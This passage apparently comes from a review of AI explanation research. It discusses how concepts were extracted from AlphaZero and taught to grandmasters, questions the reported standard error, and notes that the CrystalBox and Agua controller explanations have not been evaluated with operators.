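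Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. This version agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than those from human games, and removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

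An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also tested whether such vectors influence play. The researchers shifted AlphaZero's activations towards a concept that people had already labelled and gave it puzzles on that theme. AlphaZero solved more of them, and the vectors that had best separated positions with and without the concept helped the most. This is evidence that the method can find directions the network uses, but the test did not cover the newly discovered concepts.

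Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the new concepts. They first attempted a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
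|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one successful case, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. The seemingly harmless advance weakens the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

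Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles and averaging 0.85, cannot produce a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is still more than twice 0.32, so some improvement is likely, but its size is much less certain than the reported error implies.

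It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The first puzzles may have been harder than the last, or the lessons may have just encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it is less likely with players of this standard, who look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could resolve this. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks, but four players with at most 16 puzzles each per stage were hardly enough to do the same.

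The scoring may have missed some learning too. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* notes that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. They understood the idea well enough to consider it but still trusted familiar principles more.

### CrystalBox and Agua

Neither CrystalBox nor Agua has comparable evidence. Patel and colleagues used both methods to diagnose controllers but did not compare operators with and without the explanations.

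The studies of reward bars offer some indirect support for CrystalBox, which presents its forecasts in the same form. But those bars showed the values that the agents acted on, whereas CrystalBox's come from a separate predictor that can be wrong. An operator therefore has to judge the forecast as well as the controller, which none of the participants had to do. Anderson and colleagues' participants had also never taken an AI course, and an engineer who works with learned controllers might cope better with the mental load.

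The closest evidence on Agua is the work on CW-Net, which also describes situations in named concepts, but unlike Agua's, CW-Net's concepts feed into the decision. A direct test of Agua would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant known faults in several streaming controllers, give some engineers Agua and others a decision tree or ordinary performance logs, and measure how many faults each group finds, how long it takes, and how often it blames the wrong cause.
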